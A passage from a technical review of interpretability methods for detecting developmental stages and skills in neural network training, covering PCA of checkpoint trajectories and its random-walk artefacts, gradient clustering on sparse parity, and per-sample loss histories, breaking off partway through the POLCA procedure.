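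Hoogland and colleagues took their stage boundaries from plateaus in the local learning coefficient, then looked for cusps and vertices in the trajectory to support them. At a cusp, the curve stops and may turn sharply. At a vertex, it briefly moves as if circling a fixed point. For example, the curve (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at its top, where it circles the point (0, 0.5). Its squared distance from this point is 0.25 at t = 0 and still only 0.2501 at t = 0.1.

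As this example shows, even a plain parabola has a vertex, so a vertex in a single plot means little. Hoogland and colleagues therefore required a vertex or a cusp at the same moment in the plots of every pair of components, all indicating the same location in output space. They call such a location a "form". The table compares the stages with the forms and with other evidence from the same run.

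| Stage (steps) | Form | Change in behaviour | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–1,000) | Step 2,500 | Learns to predict zero | None reported |
| 2 (1,000–40,000) | Step 34,500 | Learns to use the earlier pairs | Some heads settle into fixed attention patterns |
| 3 (40,000–126,000) | Step 106,100 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | Many normalisation weights near the output fall to zero |
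| 4 (126,000–320,000) | Step 168,900 | The same decline continues, then ends | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| 5 (320,000–500,000) | Not analysed | None reported | None reported |

Stages 2 and 3 have the best support, with changes in both behaviour and structure. Stage 1 has clear behavioural support: predicting zero is the best strategy for a network that ignores the earlier pairs, and the average squared prediction fell to 0.1 shortly after the stage ended. Stage 4 continues the behavioural change of stage 3, so only the spread of the collapse distinguishes it. Stage 5 has no independent confirmation. The stages occurred in the same order in all five seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be noise, but this doesn't show that each stage is a separate unit of learning.

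The forms add less evidence for the stage boundaries. Two of the four, at steps 34,500 and 106,100, are within about 20% of a boundary. If four times were chosen at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 1,000 and 500,000, at least two would be this close to a boundary about 17% of the time. The form at step 2,500 comes well after the boundary it is meant to support. The form at step 168,900 falls inside stage 4, which Hoogland and colleagues take as a sign that the stage may have two parts.

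They also do not interpret the forms in the regression network, although in their language model they associated one form with predicting the start of a new word and another with induction patterns. For regression, the trajectory's geometry therefore suggests when a researcher might look for a change, but does not identify what changed.

### Matching outputs without finding the computation

A network whose outputs are close to those of ridge regression may still not be computing ridge regression. In Hoogland and colleagues' third stage, the loss on typical sequences kept falling while predictions got worse on inputs with more than about three times the usual variance. The ridge formula does not have this weakness. A PCA based only on typical sequences could place this network near ridge regression and miss the difference. Carroll and colleagues also caution that their networks may not follow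 either predictor on all inputs.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) compares a trained transformer's outputs with the least-squares line at 100 prediction points, keeping the examples in the sequence fixed. The outputs matched the line closely, but a separate regression analysis was needed to determine how the network produced them. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that transformers can implement several regression algorithms, and that probes of their internal activity can recover these algorithms' intermediate quantities. Such probes can provide evidence about the computation that is not available from PCA on outputs.

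Interpreting Carroll and colleagues' second component also relied on knowing the two predictors, ridge regression and dMMSE, beforehand. Raventós and colleagues had already shown that fully trained networks end near one or the other, depending on the number of tasks. PCA found the component without using the predictors' formulas, but they were needed to recognise it as the difference between the two predictors.

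A researcher without the formulas could still use the network trained on a new task in every sequence as a reference point in the plot. The curves would show that networks with intermediate lists temporarily behave like this network and later diverge from it. The researcher could then suspect that these networks had begun to generalise and then specialised, and could check this on new tasks.

Testing whether components correspond to parts of a mechanism requires a network whose learning is understood in more detail. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) derives one such case, a simplified transformer in which learning separates into independent processes, one for each eigenvector of the input statistics. A researcher could compare output components with the known effect of each process, but the inputs would need unequal variance in different directions.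 Carroll and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues both used inputs with equal variance in all directions, so no eigenvector stood out and this theory alone would not predict a sequence of stages.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers another candidate, on a related task with sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. In a simplified model, the loss depends on two numbers: how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and how strongly the second layer attends to positions that match the current token. The loss landscape has two flat regions separated by a sharp cliff, which correspond to the plateaus in the training loss and the abrupt drop between them. A researcher could change each number separately and check whether the outputs move along different principal components.

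## When do principal components show stages that are not there?

PCA can show turning points in any series of checkpoints that changes gradually, even if the weights move at random. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one, and this alone produces smooth curves whose turning points look like stages. The first few components can also explain most of the variance no matter how many things the network is learning.

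### A turn that no weight makes

Suppose a network has three weights, and each training step raises a different one by 1. The four checkpoints are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA gives the following positions.

| Component | Direction | Share of variance | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) | 68% | −0.85 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
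| Second | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 20% | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Third | (0.50, −0.71, 0.50) | 12% | −0.15 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.15 |

The mean checkpoint is (0.75, 0.50, 0.25). For example, subtracting it from the checkpoint after step 1 gives (0.25, −0.50, −0.25), whose inner product with the second direction is 0.35.

The second component rises and then falls, although no weight ever decreases. It contrasts the first weight with the third, so it rises when the first weight increases and falls when the third increases. The fall can look as if the network had lost something it learned.

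The same numbers could come from a network that learns three skills one at a time, with each coordinate recording its performance on one skill. The run would then have three real stages, but none of the components would match a skill. PCA can't distinguish this case from a path whose steps point in unrelated directions, because the data are identical.

### The random walk

Each step of a random walk adds an independent random change. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, and in the space of the 131,072 attention weights in Xu's networks, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 0.003. A random walk through these weights therefore resembles the example above, but with many more steps.

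Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the k-th component of a long walk follows a cosine with k half-periods. Its share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). Their proof uses circulant tables, but there is also a more direct derivation:

1. Give every step length 1 and treat the steps as orthogonal. The inner product of the positions after s and t steps is then the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t.
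2. PCA looks for a pattern u over the n checkpoints, with mean zero, that this table of inner products rescales by a factor λ. Centring the data only subtracts a constant, so Σ_s min(s, t)u_s = λu_t + constant.
3. Going from t to t + 1 changes the left side by the sum of all later values of u. Taking differences again gives λ(u_{t+1} − 2u_t + u_{t−1}) = −u_t.
4. Waves satisfy this equation. For a wave cos(ωt), the bracket equals −(2 − 2cos ω)cos(ωt), so λ = 1/(2 − 2cos ω).
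5. The sum of later values is zero at the end of the walk, where no values remain, and at the start, where it covers the whole pattern. The wave must therefore be flat at both ends, which requires a whole number k of half-periods, so ω = πk/n.
6. For large n, λ is close to n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of 6/(π²k²).

The first three components explain 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first 12 together explain 95%. The height of the kth wave is proportional to 1/k, which gives these positions if we set the first height to 1.

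| Component | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

If x is the first component and y the second, the points lie on the parabola y = x² − 0.5. Plots like this, of one component against another, are Lissajous curves. The second component reverses direction halfway through the run, the third after one third and two thirds of the run, and component k reverses k − 1 times. A researcher who inspects more components will therefore find more apparent stages.

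Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the formulas. The curves kept their shape when the noise was stronger in some directions than in others.

The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* describes a false positive from a network trained on modular addition. Its author and a colleague ran a sampler, an algorithm that moves the weights randomly around their trained values, and plotted the first two principal components. The curves looked so regular that the two researchers concluded the sampler was drifting in a hidden direction, although their other measurements showed it was stable. The author later simulated random walks with no drift and got similar curves.

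### Phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023) showed that PCA also produces waves from data that are merely smooth, or that contain the same signal at slightly different times. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that the components of smooth data are mostly slow waves, much like the output of a filter that removes fast changes. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

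*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted signals. Suppose many brain cells respond with the same curve z(t), but each with its own small shift τ. Then

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the curve. The cells share one signal, but PCA needs a second component for the slope, and larger shifts require further components.

The same would happen if a network's losses on many samples dropped in the same way but at slightly different times. The slope of the loss curve is nonzero only during the drop, so the second component would show a temporary bump. A researcher might mistake this bump for a mechanism that appears and then disappears, when it only reflects that some samples improved earlier than others.

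A researcher who applies PCA to the embeddings of the numbers could also mistake phantom oscillations for the Fourier modes of modular addition. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes two signs of phantom oscillations. Each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' main network don't fit this description, since the lowest was 14 and each had both a sine and a cosine.

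### How training differs from a random walk

Training usually has some drift, because gradients keep pushing the weights in similar directions. If the drift is steady and the run is long, the first component aligns with the drift, and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk. Even if the drift in each step is only 10% as long as the random part, it contributes five times as much variance over 1,000 steps.

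Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, puts more of the variance in the first components when the walk is short. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that this effect disappears as the walk gets longer.

Convergence changes the principal components more. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back toward it. If each step removes 1% of the distance to the minimum, the weights move almost freely for about 50 steps and then wander about seven step lengths from the minimum. The variance gradually spreads over many components, and the cosines fade. However, the pull is usually weaker in some directions than in others, and the weights travel furthest where it is weakest, so PCA can still show something close to a free random walk.

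Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with two image classifiers, a linear model and ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, ResNet-50's projected path looked almost identical to a random walk. Each component's share of the variance also matched, except that the first component's share was larger, especially near the end of training. The linear model at first moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk, and later resembled a walk that had converged.

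Cosine-shaped components are not by themselves evidence of stages, but a network that produces them may still be learning. ResNet-50 clearly was, since it reached an accuracy of 71%.

### Why explained variance says little about the number of mechanisms

If a network learned 100 unrelated skills of equal size one after another, the first principal component would explain 61% of the variance and the first 12 about 95%. A few components can therefore summarise many separate changes. Hoogland and colleagues report that the first three components explain 65%, 8% and 5% of the variance for their regression network. These shares are close to the 61%, 15% and 7% of a random walk, so on their own they are not evidence that the network learned only a few things.

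Xu draws a stronger conclusion from the weights of transformers trained on modular arithmetic, describing their movement as essentially one-dimensional. The first principal component explained 68% to 83% of the variance. In the runs that grokked, this share was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher than in simulated random walks.

This comparison rules out a random walk without drift, but one with drift could explain the result. The addition runs lasted about 30 snapshots, and over that many, a steady drift whose length is 13% to 31% of that of the random part of each change would be enough to produce shares of 68% to 83%. The runs without weight decay also had fairly high shares, so a dominant first component does not by itself indicate that a network has found a general solution.

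PCA can also make unrelated data appear to share a common structure. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 independent series, some of which wandered over time instead of returning to a fixed level. With 100 observations, the first three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance, and the problem got worse with more observations.

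### Comparing components with cosines and surrogates

Researchers who simulate molecules have a standard score for how closely a component follows the random-walk prediction. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, part of the manual for a molecular simulation program, defines the cosine content of component i as

(2/T) · (∫ cos(iπt/T) pᵢ(t) dt)² / ∫ pᵢ(t)² dt,

where pᵢ(t) is the position along the component at time t, and both integrals run from 0 to T. A perfect cosine scores 1.

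A high score for the first component is hard to interpret because motion that is not random can also score high. Steady movement in a straight line scores 0.99, and a single sudden jump halfway through the run scores 0.81. The later components are more informative, since drift mainly affects the first. According to teaching material from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry, a high cosine content in a protein simulation means that the motion has not converged, but the direction may still be meaningful.

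A surrogate is an artificial trajectory that keeps some properties of the real one and randomises the rest. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, made surrogates by shuffling the real step lengths and giving each step a random direction. It then counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. In a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average and the surrogates 14.7, so most of the apparent simplicity would also occur in a random walk. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed 82.8 and the surrogates 51.3.

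Surrogates with steps in random directions have no drift, so a real trajectory can differ from them just because training moved the weights in a consistent direction. Shuffling the order of the real weight changes is a stricter test because it preserves their directions and the total movement. In the example with three weights, every order of the steps gives the same turn in the second component, so we can't tell from the turn which weight moved first.

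Another option is to preserve the smoothness of the data. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* does this by keeping the strength of each frequency in every signal and randomising the phases. Using this method on weight changes would preserve effects such as momentum. Shuffling the checkpoints would be a poor control, because it destroys the gradual change that causes the false stages.

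### Changing the fit and checking behaviour

Fitting PCA to several runs together makes it harder for one random path to determine the components. For 24 independent random walks of equal length from the same starting point, the first two components would explain only about 7% of the variance. In Carroll and colleagues' joint fit of 24 networks, the first two components explained 27.5%. The networks therefore shared some changes, though these may partly reflect that they all learned the same familiar task.

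Researchers can also check whether a turn is real by changing which checkpoints they include. In a random walk, the second component turns halfway through whatever part of the run they analyse. If they keep only the first half, the turn moves to a quarter of the way through the full run. A turn that reflects a real event should stay near the same training step, as long as that step is still well inside the part they analyse. Switching from evenly spaced to logarithmically spaced checkpoints is another way to test this.

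Even a turn that moves may be informative. A comment on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests that when learning happens in stages, the first component tends to become a "developmental clock" that tracks progress rather than the number of steps. The second component would then turn near the midpoint of development. The commenter had only partly proved this, and the midpoint need not be a boundary between two stages.

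The most important check is whether behaviour, measured independently, changes at the time of each supposed stage. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a guide to PCA for recordings of brain activity, recommends relating trajectories to behaviour and testing them against null models or held-out data. A single match in timing is weak evidence. If a trajectory turns in the middle of a run and a researcher accepts any change in behaviour within 10% of the run on either side, a change at a random time has a 20% chance of matching.

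Carroll and colleagues address the random-walk problem in Appendix C.1, relying on a behavioural check of this kind, the loss on new tasks. Their reply is convincing for the second component because all the networks had the same checkpoint schedule. The schedule alone therefore can't explain why the turns came at different times or why networks with very short lists went straight to their final solution.

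Carroll and colleagues used two of the other checks, the joint fit and different checkpoint spacings, but did not report cosine scores or surrogate trajectories. The latter two checks would be most useful for the third and fourth components, whose meaning is still unknown.

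## Can clustering per-sample gradients recover the skills planted in multitask sparse parity?

Published evidence suggests that clustering per-sample gradients only partly recovers the planted skills. In the one direct test, samples from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average than samples from different subtasks, but the cluster sizes did not follow the planted frequencies. The test did not include a score for how well the clusters matched the subtasks. The kind of network tested also makes recovery harder, because two samples of the same subtask with opposite answers can never have gradients that point in similar directions.

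### QDG on six samples

Michaud and colleagues use similar gradients as a sign that a network handles two samples with the same mechanism. QDG has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each sample, and divide it by its length. Only its direction remains.
2. Take the inner product of every pair of directions. This gives a table of cosines.
3. Convert each cosine c to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite gradients.
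4. Choose a number of clusters, k. Spectral clustering divides each row of the similarity table by its sum and finds the k leading eigenvectors. Each sample's entries in these eigenvectors become its coordinates.
5. Group the samples with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that samples lie close to their nearest centre.

Suppose a network has two weights, and we take three samples from each of two tasks, A and B. The gradients of A1, A2 and A3 point at 0, 9 and 18 degrees, and those of B1, B2 and B3 point at 90, 99 and 108 degrees. The gradients' lengths don't matter after step 1. The angular similarities are as follows.

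| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The first eigenvector gives all six samples the same coordinate. The second, with eigenvalue 0.32, gives them 1.00, 0.88, 0.73, −0.73, −0.88 and −1.00. K-means with k = 2 therefore recovers the two tasks.

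With k = 3, the algorithm also uses the third eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is only 0.02, and it reflects small differences within each task, but k-means gives it the same weight as the second. The best three clusters are A1 with A2, A3 with B1, and B2 with B3, so adding one cluster groups samples from different tasks together.

### The direct test

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons, trained on 500 subtasks of three bits each. They drew 10,000 samples with near-zero loss, sampling subtasks in proportion to their planted frequencies, and used each sample's gradient with respect to all the weights.

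In the similarity table arranged by subtask, the blocks for single subtasks were visibly brighter on average than the rest. This shows that the gradients contain information about the planted skills, but showing that the clustering step recovers them would require comparing cluster labels with subtask labels, for example using the adjusted Rand index.

They instead compared cluster sizes with the planted frequencies. When each is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, the planted frequencies have a slope of −1.4, but the cluster sizes had a slope of about −1.1. Between ranks 1 and 100, a slope of −1.4 means a 630-fold drop, and a slope of −1.1 means a 160-fold drop.

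A method that ignored the gradients could produce a similar slope. Michaud and colleagues repeat the clustering with many values of k and measure the slope along the outer edge of the resulting curves. If a method cut the 10,000 samples into k equal groups, each would have 10,000/k members, so the outer edge would have a slope of exactly −1. The measured slope of −1.1 is closer to −1 than to the planted slope.

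Rare subtasks are part of the difficulty. Even if the network had learned all 500 subtasks, 10,000 samples would include only about 380 of them. Nearly 120 of those would appear exactly once, and no clustering method can recover a group from one sample.

### The ideal case

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, describe a simplified model in which QDG should work perfectly. Its output on a sample with subtask number i and task bits x is

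f(i, x) = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k(i, x).

The function g_k is the parity of skill k's bits (+1 or −1) on samples that belong to skill k, and 0 on all other samples. Each skill k has its own weights, a_k and b_k. The target is S·g_k, where S is a fixed scale, so the network has learned skill k when a_k b_k = S.

For a sample of skill k, the squared-error loss is ½(S − a_k b_k)². Its gradient has only two nonzero entries:

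- for a_k: −(S − a_k b_k) b_k
- for b_k: −(S − a_k b_k) a_k

The parity drops out because it appears in both the error and the output's gradient, and its square is 1. All samples of a skill therefore have the same gradient, whatever their bits or answer. Gradients from different skills have no nonzero entries in common, so they are at right angles. The angular similarity is 1 within a skill and 0.5 between skills.

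The length of the gradient rises and then falls during training. With S = 1 and equal weights a_k and b_k, it is 0.14 when the skill is 1% learned, peaks at 0.54 when the skill is one third learned, and falls to 0.014 at 99%. It reaches zero when the skill is fully learned, so step 1 of QDG cannot normalise it.

A real network also makes small errors that differ between samples. Suppose a network has learned a skill, but its output is 0.001 too high on one sample and 0.001 too low on another with the same answer. With squared error, each loss gradient is the error times the output's gradient. If the two output gradients are the same, the loss gradients point in opposite directions, and normalisation scales both up to length 1. QDG would then give the two samples an angular similarity of 0, even though they use the same mechanism.

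Michaud and colleagues' test uses cross-entropy loss, which avoids this problem. With two possible answers, the gradient always pushes towards the right one. As the loss shrinks, the whole gradient shrinks by a common factor, which normalisation removes. But the gradient's direction depends on which answer is right, and this creates a different problem.

### Gradients depend on the answer

In Nam and colleagues' model, the sign of the answer cancels. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of 0 and 1, it can't cancel. Let z be the score for "odd" minus the score for "even", and let y be +1 if the answer is odd and −1 if it is even. The loss gradient on an input x is −y∇z(x) times a positive number, so the cosine between two loss gradients is

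yy′ · cos(∇z(x), ∇z(x′)).

The second factor can be worked out. Apart from a constant scale on some terms, which depends on whether the network has one or two output scores, the inner product of the two score gradients is

1 + Σ_j [h_j h′_j + v_j² (x · x′ + 1)],

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons that are active on both inputs, h_j and h′_j are their activities, and v_j is the neuron's effect on z. The first 1 comes from the output bias and the second from the neuron's bias. Every term is positive or zero: ReLU activities are never negative, v_j is squared, and x · x′ counts the ones that the two inputs share.

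Two samples with the same answer therefore have an angular similarity of at least 0.5, and two samples with opposite answers have at most 0.5. This holds before and after training, within and between subtasks. If the score gradients of two samples from one subtask have a cosine of 0.6, their angular similarity is 0.70 if the answers agree. If the answers differ, it is 0.30, which is lower than for two unrelated samples.

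So at best, QDG should find two clusters per subtask in this network, one for each answer. With the planted frequencies, a perfect clustering of this kind would have an adjusted Rand index of about 0.63. Its cluster sizes would still have a slope of −1.4, because splitting every group in half halves all the sizes and roughly doubles all the ranks. A researcher who looked only at the slope would therefore mistake this result for complete success. The split by answer also can't explain why the measured slope was −1.1.

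By the same calculation, the bright blocks in the similarity table probably reflect something the network learned about each subtask. About half the pairs within a subtask have the same answer and half have opposite answers, so the average similarity in a block can exceed 0.5 only if the score gradients of same-answer pairs are more alike than those of opposite-answer pairs. In an untrained network, the two kinds of pairs should have about equally similar score gradients, since knowing one or two of the three bits gives no information about their parity.

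The formula also connects QDG to kernel methods, because the inner product of the score gradients is an entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel for z. On this task, QDG clusters a normalised version of that kernel whose signs depend on the answers. Taking the absolute value of each cosine would remove the signs, but this variant still needs to be tested.

### Shared neurons

Two samples can have orthogonal gradients in this network only if no hidden neuron is active on both, because shared neurons contribute only positive terms to the formula above, and these can't cancel. Even with no shared neurons, the output bias adds a small term. In other architectures, skills could share neurons and still have orthogonal gradients. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives each skill one direction in weight space, and these directions can all be orthogonal as long as skills do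 not outnumber weights. The tested network meets this condition, with about 300,000 weights and 500 subtasks, but gradients still overlap when samples share active neurons.

The network's skills probably do share neurons. Nam and colleagues found that a two-layer network needs about four hidden neurons to express one skill, so 500 neurons would be enough for 125 skills without sharing. They fitted this number to networks trained on a single skill with squared error and found that it also held for five skills, but it is only a rough guide to a network with 500.

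*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It uses a compositional version of sparse parity in which several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the bits in the selected subsets. The networks had two hidden layers and learned two separate families of subtasks. One family was subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their combination, and the other was subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination. The subsets shared no bits, so input overlap could not cause the network to mix the families.

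Removing each neuron in turn and measuring the change in loss on every subtask showed that some neurons mattered for most subtasks, including ones from both families. As many neurons as possible were then removed while a little retraining on the first combination could still restore performance on it. In many networks, this retraining also restored some performance on the second combination, although it didn't include that combination. In others, performance on the second combination was permanently lost. The amount of mixing varied a lot with the random seed.

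This experiment shows that separate skills in the data can share neurons in the network. It suggests a test of QDG, though it doesn't measure gradients itself. The 25 networks, with five seeds at each of five widths, range from well separated to heavily mixed. If shared neurons limit QDG, its clusters should match the planted subtasks less closely in the more mixed networks.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) offers more test cases. Its toy models perform several known computations using overlapping circuits, and each input needs only a few of them.

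Even in a fixed network, the similarity between two samples' gradients depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the gradients for the incoming weights by 3 and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by 3. Suppose two samples have gradients (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the first entry is for an incoming weight and the second for an outgoing one. The angle between them is 45 degrees, but it becomes 84 degrees after this rescaling and 6 degrees after the reverse rescaling. Dividing each gradient by its length does not correct this. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) mentions this symmetry as a weakness of methods that rely on the size of individual weights or gradients.

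### Rare subtasks and overlapping bits

Nam and colleagues' model learns a skill from a single example because the parity functions are built in. Their real networks needed about 800 examples to learn a skill. They suspect that a network treats a handful of samples from a rare skill as noise in a more frequent one. A network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset could fit such samples individually, and the samples would then pass QDG's low-loss filter without sharing a mechanism.

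When bit subsets overlap, the planted subtasks may not be the right units. If one subtask uses bits 1, 2 and 3 and another uses bits 1, 2 and 4, a network could compute the parity of bits 1 and 2 once and use it for both. This shared computation would make their gradients similar, and a clustering that merged the two subtasks would lose points for finding it.

In one experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with a parity that all the tasks shared. The loss on one task fell to about half a bit when the network learned the private parity, then to near zero when it learned the shared one. Each sample is polygenic, meaning that it depends on more than one skill, so assigning it to a single cluster is bound to lose information.

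The same target functions can also produce different units of learning, depending on how often each is sampled. In a two-level version of the task, the network learned the simpler "parent" functions before their "children" when samples of both were about equally common. When the children were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently without building on their parents. The planted structure alone therefore doesn't determine which skills a perfect method should find.

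Minniti and colleagues also propose a successor to QDG. At every checkpoint, they measure how much the overall training update helps each prediction by taking the inner product of the prediction's gradient and the overall gradient. They look for groups of predictions that the updates help at the same time, and one prediction can belong to several groups. On a transformer that converts numerals to English number names, the method produced 13 candidate skills. They did not test it on sparse parity, where they could have compared the groups with planted labels.

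### Simulated gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tested the clustering step separately, on artificial gradients. They gave each of 1,000 simulated subtasks a random centre in d dimensions and made its samples by adding random noise of strength σ to that centre. Subtask i had 1000/i^α samples, rounded down. They varied d from 30 to 1,000, σ from 0 to 2, and the number of clusters from 100 to 500.

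The slope for any single number of clusters depended on that number and on which part of the curve they measured. The slope of the outer edge of all the curves was more stable. With d = 1,000 and σ = 2, it rose and fell with the true exponent as they varied α from 0.8 to 1.5, but with errors of about 0.2. They therefore put the uncertainty of exponents measured with QDG at 0.2 or more. The error in the sparse parity test was about 0.3.

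Unclear similarities between pairs are not the main cause of the distortion in this simulation. With σ = 2, two samples of the same subtask have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + σ²) = 0.2. Samples of different subtasks have an expected cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 1,000 dimensions this standard deviation is 0.03, so a typical pair from one subtask is more than six standard deviations above an unrelated pair. In 30 dimensions it is 0.18, and about 14% of unrelated pairs exceed 0.2.

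The main difficulty in 1,000 dimensions is the number of small groups. With α = 1, there are 7,069 samples, and half of the 1,000 subtasks have only one. A group of m samples with excess similarity s adds a pattern with an eigenvalue of about ms to the table. Random variation of size r among n samples hides patterns with eigenvalues below roughly r√n. With r ≈ 0.03, √n ≈ 84 and s ≈ 0.2, a group needs about r√n/s ≈ 13 samples to be detectable, and only the 70 or so largest subtasks have that many. Michaud and colleagues also never requested more than 500 clusters, so the algorithm had to merge some of the 1,000 subtasks even without noise.

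### Clusters without a shared mechanism

The control bits could make QDG look successful even if the network had learned nothing, because a method that sorted the inputs by control bit would get a perfect score. Of the 300,000 input weights, 250,000 come from control bits, and each of these has a nonzero gradient only on samples of one subtask.

A shared control bit affects the similarities less than you would expect from these numbers. Two random inputs have about 25 of the same task bits on, and a shared control bit raises the count to 26. The number of shared task bits varies by about 4 from pair to pair, so the control bit is hard to detect in any one pair. But every pair from the same subtask shares it, and a clustering algorithm can add up small, consistent differences over thousands of samples.

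A related test by Adam and colleagues has the same problem. They trained a two-layer transformer on both addition and division modulo 97, then let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measured which samples' losses rose and fell together. Addition and division formed two clearly separate clusters, and losses from different tasks were almost uncorrelated. However, each task had its own input vocabulary, so the inputs alone would have been enough to separate the tasks.

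A third, small cluster is better evidence. It contained the divisions of the form 0/b, whose answer is always 0. Every other dividend is just as easy to recognise in the input, but none formed a separate cluster, so the clustering seems to reflect a difference in how the network handles this trivial case.

Several controls would help to distinguish a shared mechanism from these and other false positives in sparse parity:

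- **Control bits.** Run QDG on the untrained network, and cluster the raw inputs directly. The trained network's gradients should match the subtasks better than both.
- **Answers.** Score the clusters against the combination of subtask and answer as well as the subtask alone. Clusters that contain only odd or only even answers would look coherent to a reader, but a clustering by answer alone would have an adjusted Rand index of about zero for the subtasks.
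- **Noise.** Replace the gradients with random directions. In 300,000 dimensions, nearly all the similarities would be within 0.002 of 0.5, so any clusters would be arbitrary.
- **Number of clusters.** Report the score for a range of k, not just the best value. The frequencies fall smoothly from one subtask to the next, so the eigenvalues are unlikely to show a clear drop at the right number. If k is too large, the algorithm splits frequent subtasks arbitrarily, and if it is too small, it merges rare ones.

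## Can per-sample loss histories reveal skills that the average loss hides?

Per-sample loss histories can reveal skills that the average loss hides, provided the network learns those skills at different times or by moving its weights in different directions. On three-digit addition, the raw histories separate the digit positions but not the digits that depend on a carry. POLCA, which splits each loss change among directions in weight space, finds groups that consist almost entirely of carries. However, random directions do nearly as well, and samples can have similar histories just because they are equally common or equally difficult.

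### Clustering the raw curves

The simplest method records each sample's loss at every checkpoint and groups samples with similar loss histories. If a network acquires a skill suddenly, the loss should drop at about the same time on all the samples that need it, even if the average loss falls smoothly. Minniti and colleagues trained a feedforward network on 64 separate parity tasks, some much more frequent than others. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop for a single task.

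The planted skills in *Skill-it!* concern chains of assignments, such as r = 1, y = not r, b = not y. The first skill is to give the value of the first variable in the chain, the second is to give the value of the second variable, and so on. Clustering the loss histories from ten runs had an accuracy of 61%.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to recover skills from a single training run. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. Each answer has four digits, so their 1,250 test sums gave 5,000 output tokens, each with its own loss curve. They labelled each token with its position and whether it receives a carry. In 347 + 285 = 0632, for example, the 3 receives a carry from 7 + 5 and the 6 receives one from the tens place, while the 0 and the 2 receive none.

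Clustering the raw curves separated tokens by digit position but not by whether they received a carry. In the purest cluster, 51.4% of the tokens received a carry. Grouping tokens by position alone would give about the same purity, because 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry if all input digits are equally likely.

### How POLCA splits a loss change

A token in the hundreds place may need both digit addition and carrying, and its loss curve combines the effects of learning the two. POLCA tries to separate them in five steps:

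1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, among those at right angles to all the directions already chosen. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, after removing the earlier directions. For addition, an interval of 200 steps gives 50 directions.
2. For each token, direction and interval between checkpoints, calculate how much of the token's loss change comes from movement along that direction.
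3. Add up these amounts over time. Each token now has one curve per direction, called its projected loss.
4. Drop directions along which the average projected loss rises, since they probably reflect back-and-forth movement. For each remaining direction, also drop tokens whose own projected loss rises.
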